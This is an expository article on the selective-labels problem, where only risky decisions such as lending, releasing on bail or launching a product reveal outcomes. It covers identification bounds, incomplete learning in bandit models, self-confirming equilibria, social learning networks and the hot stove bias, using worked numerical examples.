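# The selective-labels problem in repeated decisions: learning when the safe action reveals nothing

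## What is observed when only the risky action has an outcome?

The selective-labels problem is a gap in decision-makers' evidence about their own decisions. It arises when only one of two possible actions leads to a result that shows whether the choice was right. A lender, for example, finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) also mentions hiring, where an employer sees the job performance of only the candidates it takes on. Similarly, a judge deciding bail learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only by releasing that person.

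In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases got one. When decisions are repeated over time, the same condition is called one-sided feedback, because only risky choices produce an informative result. Anyone who wants to judge a past policy, train a model on its records or decide whether an adviser is worth listening to has to work with data that lacks an outcome for every safe choice.

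### The decision and the adviser

A decision-maker faces a long series of proposals and chooses either a risky or a safe action for each one. The risky action is to lend, release, launch or trust, and its result shows whether it was the right choice. The safe action is to refuse, detain, shelve or walk away, and nothing observed afterwards gives any evidence about what the risky action would have produced. The terms "risky" and "safe" refer more to information than to danger. Jail counts as "safe" even though it harms a defendant who would have turned up in court. Economists use the same terms for the one-armed bandit, a repeated choice between a known option and an unknown one. *Be My Guinea Pig* reports an experiment on a version in which the safe option pays a guaranteed return and yields no information about the risky one.

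An adviser, which may be a person, a committee or a statistical model, reviews each proposal and recommends "go" or "stop". This advice is hard to check because, when followed, it determines whether there will be an outcome to check it against. Camara, in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, observes more generally that an expert's prediction often affects how much the public later learns about the outcome, which gives the expert some control over her own monitoring.

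Whether the outcome is observed depends on the action taken, not the advice given. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an organisation that sometimes vetoes risky advice. After a veto, the outcome stays hidden, just as it does when the adviser recommends the safe option. Conversely, a decision-maker who always obeys advice to stop never finds out whether it was right, but one who launches anyway does.

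Statisticians use the term "potential outcome" for what would happen to a case under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Each proposal has two potential outcomes, Y(risky) and Y(safe). *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes the problem by defining the recorded label as equal to the true label if the decision was 1 (bail, loan approval, hiring) and as missing ("not a number") if the decision was 0.

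Whenever someone chooses between two actions, the outcome of the other action goes unobserved. In a drug trial, patients on placebo still provide information, because the trial compares their average recovery with that of patients on the drug. Under selective labels, the safe action provides none, because its outcome is known beforehand. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes a framework that gives the outcome of a denied loan a fixed, known value and then ignores it. The only uncertain outcome is Y(risky), the outcome if the loan is granted, and it is missing for every refused applicant.

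As D'Amour notes, the notation also assumes that a case's outcome depends only on the decision it received, not on who made that decision, how they made it, or what was decided in other cases. Under this assumption, a borrower who would repay a loan approved by a loan officer would also repay it if a program had approved it. If officers who approve a doubtful loan then phone the borrower every month, the assumption fails, and the question "what would have happened if we had lent?" no longer has a single answer.

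### Three ways to learn nothing from the safe action

The clearest case is a refused loan, which has no outcome because there is nothing to repay or default on. The lender's file has an empty cell for the outcome, so the lender can at least see that it is missing.

An over-engineered project is more deceptive because it does have an outcome, and a good one. Suppose an engineer advises against a light design for a footbridge, and the builder uses twice the steel. The bridge stands, but it would have stood whether or not the light design was adequate. Its standing is therefore no evidence about the advice, though people will be tempted to credit the engineer with it. Bail decisions have the same problem. A detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so a court that detained everybody would have a perfect attendance record but could not tell from it how many of those people it needed to hold.

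The safe action can end badly without revealing anything about how the risky one would have turned out. Suppose a firm shelves a new product on its adviser's recommendation, sells the old one for another year, and loses money because of a recession. The recession was equally likely whether the new product would have been a hit or a flop, so shareholders have no grounds to blame the adviser for the loss, though they may well do so. They would also have had no grounds to praise the adviser if the economy had boomed.

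Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, shows what the bridge and the recession have in common:

odds that "stop" was right, after the result = odds before × P(result if "stop" was right) / P(result if "stop" was wrong)

For the bridge both probabilities are close to 1, and for the recession both might be 0.2. In either case the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. The refused loan has no result to put into the formula.

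An action is therefore safe in the sense used here only if the ratio equals 1 for everything that could follow. Real cases often fail this test slightly. A refused applicant may borrow elsewhere and repay, and a credit bureau may report it. A rival may launch the product that the firm shelved. Sales of the old product may fall among the same customers who would have rejected the new one, in which case the old product's results give some evidence about the new one's prospects. Such evidence can partly fill in the missing outcomes, so it is worth looking for before applying any statistical remedy.

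### A thousand proposals

Suppose an adviser judged 1,000 proposals and the decision-maker followed the advice every time. The middle columns of this table show the full truth, and the last column shows the part the decision-maker saw.

| Advice | Would succeed if launched | Would fail if launched | Total | What the decision-maker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" | 540 | 60 | 600 | 540 successes, 60 failures |
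| "Stop" | 160 | 240 | 400 | 400 blanks |
| All | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | |

The decision-maker sees outcomes only for the 600 launches, of which 540 succeeded. This 90% success rate correctly measures how often a "go" turned out well. Judging the adviser also requires the share of good proposals that the adviser let through and the share of bad proposals that the adviser stopped. The true values are 540 out of 700 (77%) and 240 out of 300 (80%), but the decision-maker cannot calculate them, because they know only that 400 proposals were stopped, not how many of those were good.

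Write *m* for the number of stopped proposals that would have succeeded. All that the record implies about *m* is that it lies somewhere from 0 to 400. Then:

share of good proposals let through = 540 / (540 + *m*)

share of bad proposals stopped = (400 − *m*) / (460 − *m*)

If every "stop" was correct, *m* is 0, and the adviser let through 100% of the good proposals and stopped 400/460, or 87%, of the bad ones. If every "stop" was a mistake, *m* is 400, and the adviser let through 540/940, or 57%, of the good proposals and stopped none of the bad ones. Both shares depend on the single unknown *m* and fall as it rises. The next table adds the money at stake, assuming for simplicity that a success gains one unit, a failure loses one, and a shelved proposal does neither.

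| Stopped proposals that would have succeeded (*m*) | Good let through | Bad stopped | Net gain from obeying "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 87% | +400 |
| 160 (the truth) | 77% | 80% | +80 |
| 360 | 60% | 40% | −320 |
| 400 | 57% | 0% | −400 |

The row for 360 describes an adviser whose "stop" carries no information. This adviser never reads the proposals and says "go" to six in every ten at random, in a business where 90% of proposals are good. On average, 600 proposals go ahead, of which 540 succeed and 60 fail, and the other 400 have no recorded outcome, exactly as in the skilled adviser's record. The skilled adviser raised the share of good proposals from 70% in the pool to 90% among those launched, while the random adviser left it at 90%. A decision-maker who sees outcomes only for launched proposals cannot tell which pool the business has, and so cannot tell whether obeying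 "stop" gained 80 units or lost 320.

One outside fact would be enough to determine *m*. If the decision-maker knew from an earlier period, when the firm launched everything, that 70% of proposals are good, then 700 of the 1,000 would be good. Since 540 of those went ahead, *m* would have to be 160.

Even without that fact, the record allows comparisons with a stricter adviser, but not with a more lenient one. Suppose a second adviser would have said "stop" to 100 of the 600 launched proposals. The outcomes of those 100 are on file, so anyone can count how many failures and how many successes the stricter adviser would have prevented. If a more lenient adviser would have said "go" to 100 of the 400 proposals that were stopped, there are no outcomes to count. D'Amour encountered this problem while consulting on small loans as a graduate student. Repayment data were available to test a model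 where it was stricter than the human loan officers, but not where it would have lent to people the officers refused. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, describe the same problem in bail decisions. They could measure the effect of jailing people whom judges had released, but could not directly measure the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed.

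Recording the advice as well as the action does not help either. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) constructs an example in which a decision-maker and an adviser each honestly favour whichever action looks better to them. The adviser knows more in one version, and the decision-maker knows more in the other. Each combination of choice, advice and result is as frequent in one version as in the other, so the record cannot be used to tell who knows more.

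### Identification, bounds and what has to be assumed

A quantity is identified when unlimited data of the kind available, together with the stated assumptions, would be enough to compute it. The 90% success rate is identified, but the 77% is not. Even with a million proposals in the same proportions, it could still be anywhere from 57% to 100%. The range of values a quantity could have, given the data, is called its bounds. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow these bounds, although it would reduce ordinary sampling error.

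Bail shows how wide the bounds can be in practice. In the New York City data that Kleinberg and colleagues analysed, judges released 73.6% of defendants before trial, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Those who failed to appear make up 11% of all defendants. If judges released everyone, the share failing to appear would be between 11%, if all the detained defendants came back, and 38%, if none did. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling them out takes knowledge from outside the data.

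Getting from a range to a single number requires an assumption about the missing outcomes. The usual assumption, called "missing at random", is that among cases with the same recorded features, those with outcomes and those without do not differ systematically. The name is slightly misleading, because outcomes can still be missing far more often for some kinds of case than for others. For example, a lender might approve one applicant and refuse another with the same income, debts and payment history. Under the assumption, the repayments of people like the first are a fair guide to what people like the second would have done.

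The thousand proposals have no features on file, so the assumption fills in the 400 blanks at the 90% rate of the launched ones. That makes *m* equal to 360, as in the row for the person drawing lots. This presupposes that "stop" carries no information, when the decision-maker wanted to find out whether it does. If more features were recorded, the adviser could have skill under the assumption, but only skill that those features already capture. Anything else the adviser noticed would have to be irrelevant to the outcome.

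Unobserved confounding occurs when the decision-maker acts on information that affects the outcome but is not in the record. For example, a loan officer may hear hesitation in an applicant's voice, or a judge may see how a defendant behaves and dresses. If such impressions help predict the outcome, refused cases are worse than their records suggest, and estimates that assume they resemble accepted cases with the same records will be too optimistic. Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether judges' impressions were useful by training a model to predict their decisions from recorded facts alone. Releasing defendants in the order of the model's ranking produced much better results than the judges' actual decisions. They concluded that the judges' departures from the model's predictions were mostly noise. This finding concerns bail in one city, and it would be rash to apply it to an experienced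 loan officer or an engineer.

Each kind of case must also have had some chance of receiving the risky action, a requirement statisticians call positivity or overlap. It can fail even when the record contains everything the decision-maker knew. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that assuming positivity is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases that humans find easiest to refuse never get an outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants has no data on such people, so any risk it assigns them is extrapolation. More generally, the model estimates how often the outcome occurs among people with given features *whom a human chose to release*, but its users tend to apply the estimate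 to everyone with those features.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines whether algorithmic policies can improve on human decisions. It derives exact values when outcomes are missing at random and overlap holds, and bounds when the human may have seen information that isn't in the file.

### One problem, several discoveries

Medical researchers met the problem early and called it verification bias. A study of a screening test needs data on who has the disease, but often only the people who test positive get the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only above some threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so there is little information on how many men below it have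 cancer. The biopsy corresponds to the risky action because it reveals whether a man has cancer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical literature to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, who also proposed a correction. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had verification bias the investigators had not recognised.

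Lenders encountered the problem in credit scoring, where guessing how refused applicants would have repaid is called reject inference. Theorists of online learning, who study rules that predict one case after another and improve as they go, call it apple tasting. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) sets out a protocol in which a learner who predicts 0 receives no feedback. Criminologists also described a version of the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues credit Bushway and Smith with warning in 2007 that existing data on offenders already reflect the courts' treatment rules. If age predicts risk, but judges send all young offenders to an effective programme, the data may show little connection between age and reoffending.

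D'Amour credits the name "selective labels" to Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and the same five researchers also used the phrase in their bail working paper of February that year. They wanted to know whether a model predicts better than a judge, and they assumed that judges see things the file leaves out. Their method, contraction, relies on differences in judges' leniency, the share of defendants they release.

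## What does a rational learner come to believe?

A decision-maker who receives proposals one at a time can revise their opinion of the adviser after each result. Even a learner who knows how often good and bad advisers succeed, applies Bayes' rule without error and forgets nothing can turn away a good adviser and never find out, because a learner who stops launching proposals also stops receiving results.

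### Updating on results

Suppose the adviser is either good or bad, and the learner starts out thinking the two equally likely. A launch succeeds with probability 0.8 if a good adviser says "go" and 0.4 if a bad one does. Both kinds say "go" equally often, so the advice alone is no evidence of which kind the adviser is. As before, a success gains one unit, a failure loses one, and the safe action yields nothing. After each result, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that the adviser is good. A success multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.4, or 2, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. Since the odds start even, they are 2ˢ/3ᶠ after *s* successes and *f* failures, in any order. If the learner hears "go" but takes the safe action, there is no result to learn from and the odds don't change.

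Following a "go" is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units on average if the adviser is good, and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 if the adviser is bad. If *p* is the probability that the adviser is good, the next launch is worth

0.6*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p* − 0.2,

which is zero at *p* = 0.25. A learner who looks only at the next payoff therefore listens as long as *p* is at least 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. If the first launch fails, *p* drops from 0.5 to exactly 0.25, and the learner gives the adviser one more chance. If that fails too, *p* drops to 0.1 and the learner stops launching. Since *p* will be 0.1 tomorrow and every day after that, they never have a reason to start again.

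### How often the learner loses a good adviser

A short argument gives the rough size of the risk. It uses a martingale, which is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Here the quantity is the odds *against* the adviser, 3ᶠ/2ˢ, which start at 1. Suppose the adviser is in fact good. Each launch then halves these odds with probability 0.8 and triples them with probability 0.2, and

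0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1,

so on average they do not move.

The learner quits once the odds against the adviser exceed 3. They were at most 3 before the final failure, which tripled them, so at the moment of quitting they lie somewhere above 3 and no higher than 9. If the learner never quits, the good adviser's successes drive the odds against them towards zero. A player can't change the average outcome of a fair game by choosing when to leave, as long as the stakes stay bounded, as they do here. So the average over both endings must still be 1:

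1 = P(quit) × (average odds against at quitting) + P(never quit) × 0

The learner therefore abandons a good adviser forever with a probability between 1/9 and 1/3.

Adding up the possible sequences of results gives a more exact answer. Two failures in the first three launches are enough to end the relationship, and a good adviser has a 0.104 probability of failing that often. The probability that the relationship with a good adviser has ended rises to 0.148 by the sixth launch and levels off at about 0.178. More than half of the risk falls in the first three launches, when each result matters most.

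The learner is certain to dismiss a bad adviser eventually, because six in ten of that adviser's launches fail and each failure moves the odds further than a success does. The only permanent mistake is therefore dismissing a good adviser, since a learner who wrongly trusts a bad one keeps launching and so gets the evidence that corrects the error.

It would be wrong to conclude that the learner is prejudiced against advisers. Picture 1,000 good advisers and 1,000 bad ones, each with their own learner. Two failures in a row at the start end things for 40 of the good ones and 360 of the bad ones. The learners' belief at that moment is 10%, which is exactly the share of good advisers among those 400. Over all dismissals, about 178 of 1,178 are mistakes, or 15%, and the learners' beliefs average 15% as well. They know that they are probably losing some good advisers, but checking any particular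 one costs more than the next launch is worth. (A similar imbalance in people who learn from experience less methodically goes by the name of the hot stove effect.)

### Paying to keep listening

Someone who cares about the future should be slower to quit. The next launch may lose money on average and still be worth making, because a success would justify many profitable launches later. Suppose the learner values each later "go" at 0.9 times the one before it. At the cutoff they are indifferent between quitting now and going on until the odds first fall below their present level. If *T* is the number of launches that takes, with 0.9ᵀ counted as zero when it never happens, then

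cutoff odds = (1/3) × (1 − average of 0.9ᵀ if bad) / (1 − average of 0.9ᵀ if good)

The two averages are about 0.818 and 0.362, so the cutoff odds are about 0.095, and the cutoff probability falls from 25% to 8.7%. The quickest way to be dismissed is now three failures in the first four launches. The chance of losing a good adviser falls from about 18% to a little under 6%.

More patience further lowers the risk of losing a good adviser but can't remove it. In the best possible case, one more launch would settle beyond doubt whether the adviser is good. If the adviser is bad, that launch loses 0.2 units on average. If the adviser is good, it opens a stream of launches worth 0.6 each, which is worth 6 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. Once the odds in the adviser's favour are below 0.2 to 6, or 1 to 30, even this perfect test is not worth running. Real launches reveal less, so the learner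 quits no later than that. By the martingale argument, the chance of losing a good adviser is therefore at least 1/90. With a discount factor of 0.99, the minimum falls to 1/900. That is small, but a learner who quits can't find out whether the adviser was good.

### Incomplete learning

Economists call this outcome incomplete learning. The classic treatment is Rothschild (1974), *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, which considers a seller who can choose among a few prices and learns how well a price sells only by charging it. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never find the best price. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the question to a much wider class of decisions. They proved that a learner's beliefs converge under general conditions but may converge to a false belief,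 so the fact that beliefs have settled is poor evidence that they are correct. In some of their cases, the optimal policy is to stop short of learning the whole truth, because learning it would sacrifice more than the knowledge is worth.

The result also holds with more than two options and with outcomes more complex than success or failure. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) gives a short general proof for data generated by the learner's own choices. But the result does depend on discounting, which means counting the future for less than the present. A survey, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), lists as a myth the claim that the Gittins index rule always leads to incomplete learning. This rule gives each option a score that includes the value of learning more about it, then picks the option with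 the highest score. It can settle on the wrong option with discounting, but Kelly proved in 1981 that it leads to complete learning when the future counts as much as the present.

Learning can also be complete under discounting if the options are linked. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis studied a case in which every option's average reward depends on the same unknown number. Using any option gives information about all the others, so their problem has no safe action in the sense used here. Even a learner who considers only the next payoff eventually settles on the best option. When lenders refuse borrowers, even weak evidence that keeps arriving afterward, such as the borrowers' records with other lenders, can eventually correct a mistake that would otherwise be permanent.

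Very patient learners often lose little from incomplete learning. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, compared the optimal policy with a crude plan that tries every option many times and then sticks with whichever did best. A patient learner loses hardly anything by following the crude plan, since the trial period is short compared with the future they care about, and the optimal policy must do at least as well. They proved that the average loss per period shrinks to zero as patience grows, whatever the truth is.

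The proof requires the learner's starting beliefs to spread some weight fairly evenly around every possibility. Without this condition, patience may not help. Fudenberg and He construct a starting belief that puts a lump of probability on one possibility, and for some true state of the world every optimal policy then chooses the worse option forever. Exploration rules with worst-case guarantees avoid this dependence on starting beliefs.

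### A cutoff in one formula

Finding the cutoff in the adviser example required a sum over many sequences. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) solved a simpler version exactly in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. One of their examples is a company that can keep drilling an established oil field or explore a new site. The old field yields a steady income *s*. If the new site is good, it produces finds at random moments, at an average rate λ per unit of time, bringing in an average income *g* higher than *s*. If it is barren, it never produces anything.

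A single find therefore proves that the site is good, and *p* jumps to 1. As long as nothing turns up, a company that devotes all its effort to the site grows steadily more pessimistic. Over a short time d*t*, its belief falls by λ*p*(1 − *p*)d*t*. A company that looked only at immediate income would give up at *p* = *s*/*g*. A company that discounts the future at rate *r* should go on until

*p*\* = μ*s* / [(μ + 1)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*], where μ = *r*/λ.

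The ratio μ measures impatience against the speed at which a good site reveals itself. As it approaches zero, so does the cutoff.

If the site is good, the chance of a permanent mistake is the cutoff odds divided by the starting odds. A barren site always yields nothing, so when the company gives up, its odds that the site is good equal the starting odds multiplied by the probability that a good site would have yielded nothing for that long. The table uses *s* = 1, *g* = 2 and a starting probability of two-thirds that the site is good.

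| Company | Gives up when *p* falls to | Chance of giving up on a good site |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at immediate income | 1/2 | 50% |
| Values the future, μ = 1 | 1/3 | 25% |
| Much more patient, μ = 0.1 | 1/12 | 4.5% |

A higher safe income has the opposite effect to patience: it makes the company explore less. If the old field paid 1.5 instead of 1, the company with μ = 1 would give up at 3/5 and miss a good site three times in four. This matters for advice, where the appeal of "stop" is often that the status quo is tolerable.

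### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Learning can also get stuck when the learner is uncertain about what other people would do, rather than about the fixed quality of an adviser or an oil site. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines the equilibrium in its title as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, but the players can repeat the same choices indefinitely without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

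Suppose a lender never lends in a certain town because he believes the people there would default, when in fact they would repay in order to get a second loan. Refusing is the best choice given his belief, and refusals never produce a default or a repayment that could test it. This is a self-confirming equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires each player's choice to be the best response to what the others would really do, because the lender would do better to lend.

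Fudenberg and Levine (2008) point out that if a policymaker wrongly expects an untried policy to work and adopts it, the consequences provide evidence that the belief was wrong. In a bad self-confirming equilibrium, by contrast, the action players choose because of their mistaken belief produces no such evidence, so they escape only if they experiment enough with actions they think are inferior.

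Fudenberg and He studied whether patient players experiment enough, in populations where players meet new opponents each period, learn from their own encounters and are eventually replaced by newcomers. As the players become more patient and live longer, behaviour approaches Nash equilibrium. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs does not require lifetimes to grow faster than patience, but the result again depends on suitable starting beliefs. In one three-player example, players treat an opponent's behaviour in one situation as a guide to the same opponent's behaviour in another. What they observe then discourages them from experimenting, and a wrong outcome persists however patient and long-lived they are. The equivalent for the lender would be using the behaviour of borrowers in one town to predict that of borrowers in another.

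### When several learners share results

In the oil example, pooling results works well if the companies cooperate. Keller and colleagues show that *N* companies maximising their average income should replace μ + 1 in the formula with μ + *N*. Ten cooperating companies thus behave like a single company with a tenth of the impatience. With μ = 1, they would go on until *p* fell to 1/12, and would miss a good site 4.5% of the time.

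Companies that act in their own interest behave differently, because all of them learn from a find but only the company that drills the doubtful site pays for it. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, describe information in this setting as a public good, which gives each company an incentive to free-ride by taking the safe income and waiting for the others' results. In the oil example, when all the companies follow the same strategy, they stop exploring at 1/3, the cutoff for a lone company, whether there are two companies or ten. The group therefore misses a good site 25% of the time, as often as a lone company would. If the companies instead take ever shorter turns at exploring, the total amount of exploration can come close to the efficient level, but they still explore too slowly.

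Bolton and Harris also found an opposite effect, now called the encouragement effect. A company may explore more, hoping that a good result will persuade others to explore too and so give it more information. This can't happen in the oil example, because only a find would persuade the others, and a find leaves nothing more to learn. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) treats a variant in which one success is encouraging but not conclusive, and the encouragement effect then appears in every equilibrium of the type studied. Most advisers are probably closer to this variant, since one good recommendation is seldom conclusive.

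Free-riding is worst when the people who would benefit from an experiment have not yet arrived. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a succession of people who each make a few choices and leave their results for whoever comes next. A firm whose managers change every couple of years is similar. Each person has some reason to experiment early in their own stint, but for any fixed length of stint, there is still a positive chance that the group tries the better option only a limited number of times and then never again. The expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to time. The result assumes that each try carries a small penalty and that everyone sees the full history, so lost records do not explain the failure.

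Seeing the full history can lead learners to abandon the better option. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. The old treatment is well understood, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get mildly discouraging results, each with probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four share these results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now favour the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again. The chance of this happening in the first round is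 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

If the most optimistic researcher had not seen her colleague's result, she would have ended the round with a belief of about 0.56 and carried on testing. Zollman then simulated larger groups, giving members random initial beliefs and limiting whose results each one could see. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member saw only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw every result, though they took much longer. When the old treatment was better, every group eventually got it right, which is the same asymmetry as with a single learner.

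The usual historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he used a stain that shows the responsible species poorly. Research on a bacterial cause largely lapsed for two decades, and the scientists who revived it later won a Nobel Prize. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) describe the claim that Palmer's study was the main reason for the lapse as a received view that needs examining, so the episode is better used to illustrate the mechanism than as proof that it operates.

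There is also good reason to doubt that groups should generally share less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions. The original simulations set the two treatments' success rates at 0.5 and 0.501, which are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers, each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better treatment's rate was 0.51, and had vanished by 0.525. Larger groups gained little from the ring even at 0.501. With 100 researchers, full sharing led to the right answer 99.12% of the time in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring led to it every time but took 1,977 rounds.

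Rosenstock and colleagues point out that withholding data is an odd way to fix a shortage of data. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse, and when they do so often enough, full sharing works better than the ring. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to have some researchers stubbornly keep testing an unpopular treatment, or to set a rule for how much evidence the group must collect before giving up on one. Both approaches help keep the group from abandoning a good treatment after unlucky early results, while still letting everyone see all the data.

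## Why does learning from experience produce too much distrust?

Most people follow some of an adviser's advice, form an impression from how it turns out, and come back if the impression is good, rather than applying Bayes' rule. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that this habit biases people against options that start badly. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

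As with rational learners, experience corrects overrating but not underrating, because a manager who thinks too little of an adviser stops launching and gets no more results. Impressions can therefore be too low on average even when good and bad luck are equally common.

### The smallest case

Take an option that yields +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true average is 0. Each learner tries it once and tries it again only if the first result was +1. The learner then estimates the option's value by averaging the results. Four learners with typical luck would end up like this:

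| Learner | First result | Second result | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | none | −1 |
| D | −1 | none | −1 |

The estimates average −0.25. Half of the learners end with estimates that are too low, and only a quarter with estimates that are too high. If C and D had also tried twice, one of them would typically have got +1 the second time, which would have raised that learner's estimate to 0 and the average of the four estimates to 0.

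The four learners saw six results in total, three good and three bad, so the results are not skewed. A firm with many such learners would get the right answer by pooling their results, but would get −0.25 by averaging their opinions, because that average gives C's single result as much weight as A's two results together.

The same arithmetic can make people seem risk-averse. Suppose the learners can also choose an option that always yields exactly 0. Half of them now prefer this steady option and only a quarter prefer the variable one, although both have the same average payoff and none of the learners dislikes risk. Denrell and March argue that this may explain some of the caution and resistance to change that people attribute to personality or culture.

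They also found that learners who adapt slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory are less prone to the bias. In the example, always trying twice before judging would remove the bias. But slow learners also stay longer with options that really are bad.

### Trying less often instead of quitting

People who form a bad impression of something often use it less but don't stop altogether. A firm disappointed by one university's graduates may still hire a few when its favourite university can't supply enough. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), a version of a 2020 conference paper, Denrell proved that the bias remains in such cases.

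In the main example, an option's results follow a bell curve with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they averaged below. The final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with an estimate below the true average.

Suppose the first two results average +1, for a total of 2. The learner then sees ten more results, which add nothing on average, so its final estimate is about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two results average −1, the learner sees only one more, so its final estimate is about −2/3, or −0.67, which is four times as far from zero.

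If the learner tries the option *k* times at first, then *h* more times after a good start or *l* more after a bad one, and σ is the standard deviation of the results, the average error is

−σ√*k* (*h* − *l*) / [√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)].

The error is zero if *h* and *l* are equal, and a learner who gives extra chances to options that start badly ends up overrating them. The error is also proportional to the standard deviation σ, so it is −0.705 when σ is 5. An erratic adviser will therefore get a worse reputation than a steady one whose advice is worth the same on average.

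Setting *l* to zero gives an error of −0.235 for a learner who quits after a bad start. One more try therefore removes about 40% of the error. The rest fades if the learner keeps sampling, but the estimate of a learner who has quit never changes.

### Right on average, too low for most

A learner who simply averages results ignores that three results are weaker evidence than twelve. Bayesian learners account for this, and Denrell proved that their beliefs are correct on average, no matter how the amount of sampling depends on early results. Even so, most Bayesian learners end up with estimates that are too low.

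He simulated Bayesian learners using the same sampling rule, with each option's true value drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. After sampling, 53.4% of the learners thought their option was worth less than 0. When he made the variance of the results five times as large, the share rose to 57.7%. The learners know that half of all options are worth less than 0, but more than half of the learners conclude that their own option is one of these.

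The earlier example of 1,000 good and 1,000 bad advisers shows how both things can be true. The roughly 1,178 learners who dismiss their adviser hold beliefs averaging 15%, and the other 822 become practically certain that theirs is good. The average belief is then

(1,178 × 0.15 + 822 × 1) / 2,000 = 0.5,

which is exactly the share of good advisers. But anyone who counted heads would find that 59% of learners distrust their adviser, when only 50% of the advisers are bad. The distrustful majority holds its view with some doubt, and the trusting minority is nearly sure.

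### When the bias changes direction

The same bias appears in data from clinical trials that send more patients to whichever treatment is doing well, and from websites that show the more popular version of a page more often. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that the expected average result of each option in such data is never above its true value, and is below it whenever the option's own results affect how often the procedure tries it. They also devised a correction for the bias.

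The proof relies on two conditions. First, a better record for an option never makes the procedure less likely to choose it, other things being equal. Second, when the procedure passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it chooses.

Suppose two treatments, A and B, each cure half of all patients. In a trial with three patients, the first gets A, the second gets B, and the third gets whichever did better, or A if they tied. If this trial is repeated many times, the cure rates recorded in each trial average 43.75% for both treatments.

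Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, objected that the title of the earlier paper could mislead practitioners. Its result applies to an option picked in advance and examined at a time fixed in advance. They showed more generally that the expected error in an option's average result is

−(covariance of the average and the number of tries) / (expected number of tries).

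The covariance is positive when longer records tend to have higher averages. For the four learners, the covariance is 0.375 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, which again gives −0.25.

If people stop testing sooner after good results, the bias reverses, and their records overstate the option's success rate on average. Suppose someone tests an option with a 50% success rate and stops at the first success. Half the time the record is one success in one try, a quarter of the time it is one success in two tries, and so on. The recorded success rates average 69%.

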